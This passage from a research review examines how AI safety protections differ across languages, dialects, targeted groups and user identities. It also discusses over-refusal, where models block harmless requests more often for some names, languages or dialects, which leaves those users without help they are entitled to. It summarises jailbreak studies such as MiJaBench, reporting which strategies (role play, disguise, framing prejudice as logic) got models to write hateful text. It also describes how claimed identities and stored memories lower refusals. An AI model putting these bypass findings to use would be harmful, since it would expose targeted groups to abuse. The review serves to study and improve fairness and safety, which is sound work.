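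Later training can also weaken refusals that a model already has. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Upadhayay and Behzadan, who found that teaching a model a new language could make it less safe even when all the new training data was harmless. An existing chatbot's safeguards may therefore not survive when someone adapts it to an African language.

The results on activations suggest that the main cause differs between languages. Where harmful requests still score clearly above harmless ones, the model can tell them apart but lacks the safety training to turn that difference into a refusal. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labelled examples of each kind in a low-resource language were often enough to improve the cut-off for their scores, which would be surprising if pretraining had failed altogether. In the lowest tier of *Minionese*, where the difference nearly vanishes, limited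 pretraining is the more likely cause.

The amount of text in a language only roughly predicts which case applies. Ifebi and colleagues placed Swahili in the third tier with Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, but harmful requests in Swahili barely activated the main refusal direction in any of the three models. Aya failed to refuse 95 per cent of them.

### When misunderstanding looks like safety

As the Swahili results for Qwen suggested, a model can look safe because it fails to give a usable answer. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the Llama 2 chat model gave relevant replies to 90.8 per cent of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 36.8 per cent in low-resource ones. Of those relevant replies, 35.6 per cent were harmful in high-resource languages and 57.0 per cent in low-resource ones. Multiplying the two rates gives about 32 harmful answers per 100 prompts in high-resource languages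 and 21 in low-resource ones, so by that count the model was safer in low-resource languages, but only because fewer of its replies were relevant.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, separated a model's willingness to help from its ability to help. They gave ten models a harmful request and the address of a web page that would assist with it. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and then write an answer. The table compares two of the models and gives harmful answers as a percentage of the cases where the model opened the page.

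| Model and language | Opened the page | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, English | 64.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Swahili | 98.0 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, English | 49.2 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Igbo | 79.3 | 76.5 |

The small Llama model opened the page for almost every harmful request in Swahili, so caution is unlikely to explain why it gave fewer harmful answers than in English. Sonnet 4 was more willing to open the page in Igbo and could use what it found. Nawal and colleagues made four small models answer in Chinese or Hindi and checked a sample of the answers that weren't harmful. Only 40.0 per cent were real refusals. In another 51.5 per cent, the model either said it had trouble with the language or failed to do the task.

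A model does not need to write Igbo well to open a page, so this first decision is better evidence of a missing safeguard than the final answer is. The four commercial models opened a page for 39.1 per cent of harmful requests in English and 73.3 per cent in Igbo. For harmless requests, the rate was about 95 per cent in both languages. The models were therefore worse at holding back from harmful requests in Igbo, not more willing to open pages in general.

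A model that misunderstands a request can also look more dangerous than it is. Wang and colleagues, Ifebi and colleagues and Ivanova all count any reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, so a fluent answer to the wrong question counts against the model. Ifebi and colleagues filtered out incoherent replies, but their filter checked language, length and characters, not whether the reply addressed the request. Their highest failure rates, such as 97 per cent for Llama in Zulu, therefore probably include some harmless misunderstandings. Atil and colleagues set aside replies that don't address the request, which is one reason the figures for a language can differ so much between studies.

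### A moved boundary and an untriggered safeguard

The image classifiers in the second section lose accuracy on some classes for a different reason. In the two-Gaussian theorem, adversarial training improves the average by moving a shared boundary, which helps one class but hurts the other.

Safety training can raise the scores of harmful English requests above the threshold while leaving the scores of Swahili requests unchanged, as with the invented group C in the first section. The average objective contributes to this, since training that is mostly in English can reach a low average loss without Swahili. It also contributes to the image classifier's uneven protection, but the classifier protects one class at the expense of another, whereas English speakers gain nothing when a refusal fails to trigger in Swahili.

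The model still needs a boundary between harmful and harmless requests within each language. If all the scores in a language are too low, the model will answer more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. If they are too high, it will refuse more of both. High scores would be consistent with the greater caution of Claude Opus 4.6 in Arabic, although nobody has published the activations that would confirm this.

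If a developer tried to fix language B by lowering the threshold to 1 for every language, the model would begin refusing ordinary questions in language A. That threshold lies midway between B's harmful and harmless requests, but the typical harmless request in A scores 2. A separate threshold for B would avoid this problem. No threshold would help much in language C, because the model would have to refuse nearly everything to refuse the harmful requests.

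## Protection that depends on who is targeted and who is asking

Language models can also protect people unequally within a single language. Whether a model refuses a request can depend on whom the request would hurt and on who seems to be asking. The safety of an answer also depends on the user's circumstances. For example, an answer about how long a person can survive without food is harmless for most people but may be unsafe for someone with an eating disorder.

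### The MiJaBench audit

MiJaBench is a set of 43,961 jailbreak prompts, each designed to make a model write hateful text about one of 16 minority groups. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) used it to test 14 models. The English part covers 13 groups and the Portuguese part nine, with about 2,000 prompts per group in each language.

Each prompt began as a hateful statement from an existing collection. A large model, Qwen3-235B, turned it into a request, using one of 21 kinds of setting, such as history or mythology, and one of four jailbreak strategies, such as role play. The requests present the prejudice as fact, because a model could answer an open question with a harmless correction.

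A panel of three judge models classified the 615,454 answers as safe or harmful by majority vote. On 2,112 answers that people had also labelled, the panel's classifications matched the human labels 90.5 per cent of the time. The best single judge did equally well, but Brito and colleagues used a panel to reduce the influence of any one model's biases.

Within a single model, the defence rate differed by up to 42 points between groups. *The Selective Safety Trap*, a conference abstract about the same work, gives the figure as 33 points. For each group that appears in both languages, the table shows how many points its defence rate was above or below the overall average across the models.

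| Group targeted | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| People with disabilities | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The largest models had wider gaps in English. Their defence rates were at least 15 points above average for Black people, and 7 to 20 points below average for people with physical disabilities.

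In Portuguese, the order of the groups was similar, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 9 points instead of 20. Brito and colleagues suggest that safety training is mostly in English and reflects which groups get the most attention in American public debate. That is plausible, but the Portuguese prompts also came from a different collection of hateful statements, and each average covers a different set of groups.

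The jailbreak strategy mattered even more than the group. In English, the models resisted about 39 per cent of prompts that disguised the request, for instance in code or unusual spelling, but only 7 per cent of those that presented the prejudice as an exercise in logic. Some of the apparent resistance to disguised prompts may be confusion, because the judges were told to count a change of subject as safe.

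The attacks that Brito and colleagues describe as identical use the same strategies and settings for every group, but the hateful statements differ, and some may be easier to recognise as hateful than others. One published example starts from a stereotype about a group's height, another from the claim that a religion teaches children to hate. The margin of error for each group is only about 2 points, so chance can't explain a 20-point gap, but differences between the statements could explain part of it. Using the same statement for several groups would be a fairer test, although many stereotypes make no sense when applied to another group.

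The models are from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, plus GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their defence rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Whether larger models protect groups less equally

Brito and colleagues also report that the gap between groups widens as models grow. Their main example is Qwen3, which they tested in versions from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The table compares the standard deviation between groups for the smallest and largest versions in English.

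| Qwen3 version | Average defence rate | Standard deviation between groups | Standard deviation divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 2% | 0.4 points | 0.20 |
| 32B | 16% | 6.2 points | 0.39 |
| Increase | 8-fold | 15.5-fold | about 2-fold |

The fifteenfold increase is misleading because the small model had almost no protection. It failed to stop 98 per cent of the attacks, and no group's defence rate could be far below the overall 2 per cent. If every group's rate had risen eightfold, the standard deviation would also have risen eightfold, to 3.2 points. The actual figure is about twice that, so after allowing for the eightfold rise, the larger model's protection is about twice as uneven.

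Even the factor of two is rough, because the published figures for the small model are rounded, and the unrounded ones could put it anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.9. With 2,000 prompts per group and a 2 per cent defence rate, random variation alone would also produce a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, most of the 0.4 that Brito and colleagues measured. The small model may therefore have had hardly any real gap between groups.

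The larger model still protected groups unequally, resisting 31 per cent of attacks on Black people but only 7 per cent of those on people with mental disabilities and 8 per cent of those on people with physical disabilities. The last two rates probably tripled or quadrupled, since the spread was so small that every group must have started close to 2 per cent, though Brito and colleagues say protection for these two groups stagnated. The larger model protected every group better and some much better, just as adversarial training helped image classifiers more with cars than with cats.

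Size alone doesn't determine the result. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had an average defence rate of 36 per cent and a standard deviation of 5.9 points, or 0.16 of the average. It was safer than the 32B version of Qwen3, and its defence rates varied less relative to their average. Brito and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model's size doesn't make unequal protection inevitable, but they warn that equal rates in a small model may only mean that it protects nobody.

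Results from CLEAR-Bias, an earlier and smaller benchmark, support the view that training matters as well as size. Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*. They found that some small models were safer than larger ones, and that newer generations were only slightly safer than older ones.

### Whether models memorise rules for particular groups

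Brito and colleagues conclude from the uneven defence rates that models memorise safeguards for particular groups instead of learning a general concept of harm. The results fit that explanation, but the study lacks two comparisons that would help rule out others.

The study tested all 14 models only after instruction and safety training, so we can't calculate how much that training added to the gap. A model might learn from pretraining to recognise racism more readily than contempt for disabled people. Equal safety training for every group could then still produce unequal defence rates.

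The benchmark also has no harmless control prompts, as Brito and colleagues acknowledge. Without harmless prompts about the same group, a high defence rate doesn't show whether a model recognises harm or only reacts to a word. A model that refused every prompt mentioning Black people would have a perfect defence rate for that group, but Black users would have trouble getting help with ordinary questions about their own lives.

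Brito and colleagues found that extra preference training made a small model safer for a group left out of the training data, so models can learn safeguards that carry over between groups. We can't infer from this what the other models had learned from their original training.

### Other audits rank the groups differently

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models with about 250,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which also supplied the hateful statements for MiJaBench's English prompts. Half of the prompts were toxic and half harmless, with no jailbreaks added. They report that models protect racial and religious groups well but are much more vulnerable to attacks on people with disabilities.

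Their own figures show this clearly in only one model, Airavata, developed in India. It gave harmful answers to 9.0 per cent of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2 per cent of all toxic prompts. All but four models stayed below 1 per cent for every group. In those four, including Airavata, prompts about physical disability produced fewer harmful answers than the model's average.

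Among the safer models, the differences between groups are only a few hundredths of a percentage point, which is too small to trust, partly because the two judge models disagreed by much more than that. Across the whole test, one judge rated 0.11 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to toxic prompts as harmful, and the other rated 1.12 per cent as harmful.

Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B appear in both audits. Without jailbreaks, neither gave harmful answers to more than 0.2 per cent of toxic prompts about any group, according to the main judge. But Llama 3.3 70B was among the large models with wide gaps on MiJaBench. Claude Sonnet 4's gap between English and Swahili also appeared only under a jailbreak.

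Other tests differ on which groups get the least protection. Cantini and colleagues found that biases about age, disability and combinations of identities were among the most prominent, which matches MiJaBench's result on disability. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), an audit of GPT and Gemini models that alter photographs, reports more refusals when a request named an Asian or Hispanic identity than a Black or White one, and more for "gay" than for "straight". But refusing to alter a photograph may withhold a harmless service instead of preventing abuse, so these rates don't measure protection in the same way.

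### The speaker named in a request

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, used more closely matched requests than MiJaBench does. They wrote 80 templates asking for a joke by one kind of person about another, with both harmless and malicious intentions, then swapped the two identities. Since nothing else changed, any difference in refusal rates has to come from the identities or their roles.

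Five models responded to 48,400 such requests, covering 33 identities. For each joke in the first column, the table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused it than the same joke with the identities reversed. The identity pairs shown had the largest differences in their categories.

| Joke requested | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
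|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy speaker, poor target | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied speaker, physically disabled target | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Straight speaker, gay target | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| White speaker, Black target | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |

Jokes by able-bodied people about disabled people had the highest refusal rates of any category. This almost reverses the order in MiJaBench, where disabled people had the least protection. The two studies used different models and requests, and a model might detect contempt in an openly insulting joke about disability but miss it in a long jailbreak. Developers therefore can't assume that the group least protected in one benchmark is also the least protected against other kinds of harm.

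Kim and colleagues also measured how much the speaker matters when the target stays the same:

SE(A → B) = RR(A → B) − RR(B)

SE is the speaker effect, RR(A → B) is the refusal rate for jokes by A about B, and RR(B) is the refusal rate for jokes about B when the request names no speaker. A negative SE means that the model refuses less often when the request names the speaker. Naming a fat speaker lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate for jokes about fat people by 45 points, while naming a straight speaker raised Claude's refusal rate for jokes about bisexual people by 20 points.

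The model can't verify the speaker's stated identity, so a user can change how well the target is protected by claiming a different one. Kim and colleagues treat any difference between the two directions as unfair because they hold that changing only a sensitive attribute should not change the output. But equal refusal rates aren't obviously the right goal. A joke that mocks poor people may do more harm than one that mocks the wealthy, and many people would judge the two differently. The case for equal treatment is stronger when the joke is harmless and the model refuses it only because of who is telling it.

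### Answers that are safe for some users only

The studies above test whether a model will harm someone other than the user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced U-SafeBench, a benchmark for whether a model recognises that an ordinary answer could harm a particular user or help that user do harm. It has 157 user profiles, based on medical conditions and criminal records, and 1,507 instructions that are safe for most people but dangerous for someone with the given profile. In one example, a pregnant user asks a shopping assistant to buy alcohol.

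The model sees each instruction together with a profile. Its safety score is the share of these instructions that it refuses. Another 429 instructions come with a profile that makes them harmless, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record, and the helpfulness score is the share of these that the model carries out.

On average, 18 models refused only 18.6 per cent of the dangerous instructions and carried out 81.6 per cent of the harmless ones. The safest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 63.8 per cent for safety and 69.5 per cent for helpfulness. Three of the models were versions of the guard classifier Llama Guard, and none scored above 6 per cent for safety. These are all old models, and current ones may do better.

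The average safety score was 42.7 per cent for instructions that could assist illegal or unethical activity, 16.7 per cent for risks to mental health and 10.3 per cent for risks to physical health. The type of task may explain much of this difference, rather than neglect of users' illnesses. The models refused 43.1 per cent of dangerous questions but only 9.9 per cent of dangerous tasks for an autonomous agent, such as buying a product. In almost every model, the score for physical health was close to the score for agent tasks, so the two categories probably overlap heavily. Models may be less cautious about purchases than about physical health.

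The researchers also tried a simple remedy: they asked each model to list what it should avoid telling or doing for the specific user, then answer using that list. Across the 15 models other than Llama Guard, average safety rose from 21.3 to 28.0 per cent, while helpfulness fell by about 2 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more, from 63.8 to 83.5 per cent, and became slightly more helpful. The other models may have known too little about the risks or failed to act on their own lists.

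U-SafeBench always pairs dangerous instructions with a medical condition or criminal record, and harmless ones with a general profile. A model that refused every request from users with depression and helped everyone else would therefore get full marks for safety on those users' instructions and lose no marks for helpfulness. A fair test would also include requests from users with depression that are harmless for them. The scoring also counts only refusals as safe, although someone with an eating disorder who asks about going without food may need a careful, supportive answer more than a refusal.

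### Vulnerable users and ordinary advice

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) scored the quality of advice instead of counting refusals. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ordinary questions about health and money, with no information about the user. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a low income, a chronic illness and little social support.

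A judge model then scored each answer for safety on a scale from 1 to 7, once without a user profile and once with one. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable user. For users with medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For users with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

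The chatbots had no information about these users, so the lower scores show only that general advice can suit an average user and still be risky for someone with fewer resources. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about a point remained between judgements made with and without the full profile.

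The researchers tried adding facts in two orders, one based on how relevant professionals considered them and the other on how likely ordinary users said they would be to mention them. The order made no significant difference, mainly because the two lists were similar. For health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of their first five facts. Users may therefore be willing to mention much of what matters, though what they say they would disclose may differ from what they type.

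The size of the gap is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts. A judge given details of a user's debts and illness might score almost any answer lower, including the best available one. Having the judge score advice that a professional wrote for each profile would show how much of the gap a chatbot could close.

Stating the user's identity in a prompt can also make a chatbot less useful. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that models responded with clarifying questions disproportionately often when prompts included this information. The study counted these questions as refusals.

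### When memory lowers a model's guard

Many chatbots now remember facts from earlier conversations. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how harmless memories affect answers to harmful requests. They gave five models the same requests with and without memories of a fictional user's hobbies, work and plans, using five memory systems. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

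| Model | Without memory | Safest memory system | Least safe memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1 | 26.8 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 | 30.9 |

Guo and colleagues found that giving models memories of the user made harmful answers more common in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The relative increases ranged from 15.8 per cent (about 4 percentage points) to 243.7 per cent (about 22 percentage points). For requests about self-harm, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1 per cent to between 20 and 40 per cent, depending on the memory system. Guo and colleagues argue that the memories make a dangerous request look justified. For example, a model that remembers a user's interest in hiking may treat a dangerous question about fire as a question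 about campfires.

This is consistent with the small benefit of disclosure that Kempermann and colleagues found. Their users asked ordinary questions, and personal details can help a model give better advice on those. Guo and colleagues used requests that the model should have refused, where the same kind of detail can suggest an innocent reason for asking.

To see whether some users lose more protection than others, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about one theme (irritability, depression, disease, money trouble or loneliness) to a user's history. In GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to the theme, while the rate for unrelated requests stayed about the same or fell. A longer history alone would not produce that pattern. The test used one model, one memory system and only two fictional users per theme, so it is too narrow to establish how common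 the problem is. But it suggests that someone who has told a chatbot about a difficulty may get less protection from harmful answers about it than a user with no chat history.

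## False refusals and poorer answers as unequal costs

A safeguard can be unfair even if it protects everyone equally well. If it blocks harmless questions more often in Korean than in English, or makes the Korean answers less useful, Korean speakers lose more help for the same protection. People notice a refusal but seldom notice when an answer leaves something out, because they never see the fuller version.

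### Safety Cost and Safety Gain

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured false refusals and poorer answers in four open models. They paired each model with a copy that lacked its refusal behaviour and compared the pair's answers to the same prompts, which helps isolate the safeguard's effect.

The prompts were harmless but looked risky, like the earlier example of how to "kill" a Python process. Yoon and colleagues took 100 from each of three existing collections and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then judged which copy's answer was more helpful. Their measure for a language L is

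Safety Cost(L) = share of comparisons in L won by the copy without the safeguard

A tie counts as half a win for each side, so a cost of 50 per cent means that the safeguard made the answers neither better nor worse on balance. Safety Gain measures the benefit, using a separate set of harmful requests:

Safety Gain(L) = unsafe answers without the safeguard − unsafe answers with it

For Gemma 3 in English, the safeguard cut unsafe answers from 83.8 to 5.4 per cent, a gain of 78.4 points.

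Yoon and colleagues conclude that the Safety Cost is consistently higher for people who don't use English. The table gives the average Safety Cost over the three collections in per cent, and the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | English | Mean of the other five languages | Gap | Gap for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
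| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Only two of the four models match the headline result. Llama shows almost no gap between user groups, and in Qwen3 English speakers are the worst affected. The Llama comparison may also be a weak test, because even its copy without the safeguard gave unsafe answers to only about a third of harmful requests, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for the other models' copies. That copy may therefore have kept some of its earlier safety behaviour.

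In Gemma and Qwen 2.5, the cost is below 50 per cent in every language, which means that the judge usually preferred the answers from the model with its safeguard. Speakers of the other languages therefore gained from the original model too, but less than English speakers did. The originals probably won so often partly because removing the refusals also damaged the copies. Gemma's average score on general tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2.

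Damage of that kind could create a false gap if it were worse in English. Yoon and colleagues found about equal damage across languages on general tests. But on the English prompts, the answers from Gemma's copy were typically only 71 per cent as long as the original's, while in the other languages they were about the same length. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, about 70 per cent of the gap remained for both Gemma and Qwen 2.5.

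They also repeated the comparison with 300 everyday instructions that didn't look risky. The gap disappeared for Qwen 2.5 (−0.1 points) but was still 6.2 points for Gemma, so roughly a third of Gemma's gap may be unrelated to the safeguard. The control is imperfect because the main test included an instruction to be concise and the control didn't. The evidence that the safeguard has worse side effects outside English is therefore strongest for Qwen 2.5, although its gap is smaller than Gemma's.

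### Less useful answers without a refusal

Refusals explain only part of these gaps. Qwen 2.5 refused 9 of the 100 XSTest prompts in both English and Korean, yet its Safety Cost was 34.5 per cent in English and 52.0 in Korean. Gemma refused 1 OR-Bench prompt in English and an average of about 7 in the other languages, while its average Safety Cost rose by almost 20 points.

The third collection, OR-Bench-Hard, contains the prompts that look most dangerous, and refusals matter much more there. Gemma refused 22 per cent of them in English and 42 per cent in the other languages, while the cost was 24 per cent in English and 48 per cent in the others. An audit that counted only refusals would find most of the gap on these prompts but miss much of it on milder ones.

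For pairs in which both copies answered, another model, GPT-4.1, classified the judge's reasons for its choice. The most common reasons were more practical detail and broader coverage of the subject, followed by accuracy and clarity. In one example, a user asks how to test security cameras. The model with the safeguard lists ten checks, and the copy without it lists fourteen, including the camera's movement and its connection to an alarm.

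A list that is four items shorter is a small loss, and it may not be due to caution, since two copies of a model can differ by chance. The pattern over many answers is better evidence. The reasons were similar in every language, however, so they show what users lose but not why users of some languages lose more.

### Less protection at a higher cost

Yoon and colleagues plotted each language by its Safety Gain and Safety Cost and compared it with English. A language with a lower gain and a higher cost is in what they call the double-penalty zone. Arabic is in this zone for Llama. The safeguard lowered unsafe answers by 18.4 points in Arabic, compared with 22.5 in English, and the Safety Cost was 54.7 per cent, compared with 50.1. Llama still gave unsafe answers to 15.2 per cent of harmful requests in Arabic, about twice the English rate of 7.9.

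They report that most non-English results fall in this zone, but in their published figures only nine of the twenty combinations of model and language do. Four of the nine are for Gemma, whose gains in those languages were only 1 to 2 points below its gain in English. That difference, three to seven requests out of 315, is too small to show weaker protection.

Safety Gain can also mislead because it depends on how unsafe the model was without the safeguard. Qwen 2.5 in Thai falls in the double-penalty zone with a gain of 56.8 points, compared with 59.4 in English. But with the safeguard, the model gave unsafe answers to 3.2 per cent of harmful requests in Thai and 6.7 per cent in English. The gain was lower in Thai only because the model without the safeguard gave fewer unsafe answers in Thai than in English.

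### Why a low cost can be a bad sign

A model with no working safeguard in a language will never refuse a harmless question in it, so its Safety Cost there will be low. Qwen3 in Korean shows part of this pattern. Of the six languages, Korean had the lowest Safety Cost (43.8 per cent), but also the lowest gain and the highest rate of unsafe answers (10.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent in English). A low Safety Cost can also accompany good protection. In Chinese, Qwen3's Safety Cost was slightly lower than in English, and it gave about half as many unsafe answers.

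Yoon and colleagues then trained their own pair of models, which avoids any damage from removing refusals. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter base model and learned from the same 60,000 instructions, balanced across languages. One received another 20,000 ordinary instructions in those languages, while the other received 20,000 safety examples in English.

English had the highest Safety Cost in this experiment, at 57.9 per cent. The mean for Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai was 41.6 per cent, with Korean left out because the small models often wrote it badly. The paper's explanation is that a safeguard learned in English hardly engaged in the other languages, which fits the weak refusal signals that other researchers have found inside models. On this account, the higher Safety Cost for English speakers came with protection that speakers of the other languages mostly did not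 receive.

The explanation is plausible, but Yoon and colleagues didn't report how often the two models gave unsafe answers, which would have tested it. An inactive safeguard also wouldn't fully explain the result. If the safety examples had no effect in Thai, the two models should have been about equally helpful, but the one with safety training won about 60 per cent of the comparisons. The safety examples may have improved its answers in general. Even so, the experiment shows that English speakers can fare worst, so a developer can't assume that speakers of other languages always will.

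### Names and identities

Safeguards can also disadvantage some speakers of a language more than others. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan et al., 2024) tested Llama models on harmless sentence completions, changing only the name. Llama 2 completed a sentence about John getting into a plane by sending him to Hawaii. When the name was Mohammed, it refused on the grounds that it should not refer to "harmful or violent acts".

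The researchers labelled more than 21,000 completions by hand. They counted refusals with prejudiced explanations separately, as "harmful refusals". The table shows the percentage of ordinary refusals for the names with the highest and lowest rates.

| Llama 2 chat model | Muslim names | White American names |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 22 | 2 |
| 13B | 27 | 4 |
| 70B | 40 | 26 |

Llama 1, which had much less safety training, never refused, but 6 per cent of its completions were harmful. In Llama 2 that rate fell almost to zero, while harmful refusals rose to between 3 and 9 per cent. An automatic toxicity classifier flagged none of the Llama 2 output, because the refusals were polite. Chehbouni and colleagues call the result a quality-of-service harm, meaning a system works less well for some groups. These models are old, and the two generations differ in more than safety training.

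Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, told models the user's identity in lines such as "I am Muslim". They tested 31 identities and measured how often the models refused unsafe requests and how well they answered general-knowledge questions. One model had attempted a maths problem about renovating and selling a house, but objected to it when told the user was Muslim, on the grounds that the question promoted illegal activity.

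No group got worse results in every model. Stating any identity made GPT-3.5 less accurate but GPT-4o more accurate. Some patterns recurred, such as safer answers for users described as minors and less safe ones for non-binary users. Vijjini and colleagues summarise the differences in a bias score, which measures how far an identity's results typically are from the average over all identities. The score doesn't show which groups do worse, and it counts extra caution with a child as bias, although most people would want that caution.

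In three small models, they found that the bias in general-knowledge accuracy tended to rise when the models were trained to follow instructions, and that later preference training reduced it slightly. Some of the difference in accuracy between user groups may therefore come from training unrelated to safety. But the bias may have been low before instruction training only because the models still answered poorly for everyone.

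### How much the identity matters

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared identity with other possible causes of false refusals. They asked 16 open models to judge texts as a particular kind of person would, using 15 identities, three tasks and nine ways of wording the prompt. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the identity and the wording.

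Llama 2 13B refused 87 per cent of requests to rate how offensive a text was, while Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1 per cent. Newer Qwen models also refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma. Averaged over the models, refusal rates were highest for a Black person (14.7 per cent) and a White person (12.3 per cent), and lowest for an able-bodied person (4.2 per cent). The third racial identity, an Asian person, was not among the five most refused, so the mention of race alone doesn't explain the two high rates.

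Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of identity. They prompted the model to adopt the view of someone from a given group, so the refusal rates don't show how it would treat a user from that group. They also counted any reply that began with "No," as a refusal, which could include ordinary answers to prompts such as "Would a Black person classify …?"

### Requests to clean up hate speech

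A moderator may want a chatbot to rewrite an abusive post without the abuse. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave this task to nine models. The models refused between about 3 and 32 per cent of requests, depending on the model and the collection of posts. The researchers also counted replies that completed the rewrite but added a moral lecture.

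To see which subjects the models refused most, they calculated

R = share of the refused posts that concern a group ÷ share of all posts that concern it

Nationality had the highest average R of any category, at 1.63. At that value, posts about nationality that made up 10 per cent of a collection would make up 16.3 per cent of the refusals. Religion followed at 1.49 and political ideology at 1.36, while disability was at 0.99 and gender and sex at 0.81.

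These ratios may partly reflect how toxic the posts were. The models tended to refuse the more toxic ones, and Im and colleagues didn't compare equally toxic posts about different groups. If the posts about nationality were more toxic than those about gender, R would be higher for nationality even if the target had no effect on the models' responses.

The same study found large differences between languages. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40 per cent of the Spanish requests, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44 per cent of the Chinese ones. The Spanish and Chinese posts came from different collections, so language may not be the cause. In a better comparison, translating the same English posts into Chinese cut GPT-4o mini's refusals from 11.8 to 1.1 per cent. Im and colleagues suspect that models often fail to recognise unsafe Chinese text. If so, this is another case in which a low refusal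 rate may be a sign of weak protection.

### False alarms in guard classifiers

Guard classifiers can reject harmless text because of how someone writes, much as the speech defences rejected some accents more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of automated moderation, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the data, since they called fewer tweets offensive when told the likely dialect. The overview also reports that classifiers can wrongly treat a group's name as a sign of abuse if the name appears mostly in abusive training examples.

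Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested newer filters that screen prompts for image generators. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties. The table compares NSFW-T, an open filter, with OpenAI's moderation service. All figures are percentages.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts blocked, NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught, NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught, OpenAI |
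|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 71.6 | 30.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 88.1 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 76.1 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 74.1 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 69.4 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 73.2 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T blocked twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English, but it also caught more of the harmful ones. It seems more likely to flag prompts in this dialect whether or not they are harmful. In Chicano English, its false alarm rate was 28 points higher than in standard English and its detection rate less than 5 points higher, so users had many more harmless prompts blocked for little extra protection. In Jamaican English, it blocked fewer harmless prompts and caught more harmful ones than in standard English. OpenAI's service blocked almost no harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed slightly more harmful ones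 in most of the dialects than in standard English.

Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the false alarms. Kim, Choi and Kim added random typing errors to the standard prompts until the text was about as far from the original as the dialect versions were, by a numerical measure of similarity. NSFW-T's false alarm rate changed by less than half a percentage point.

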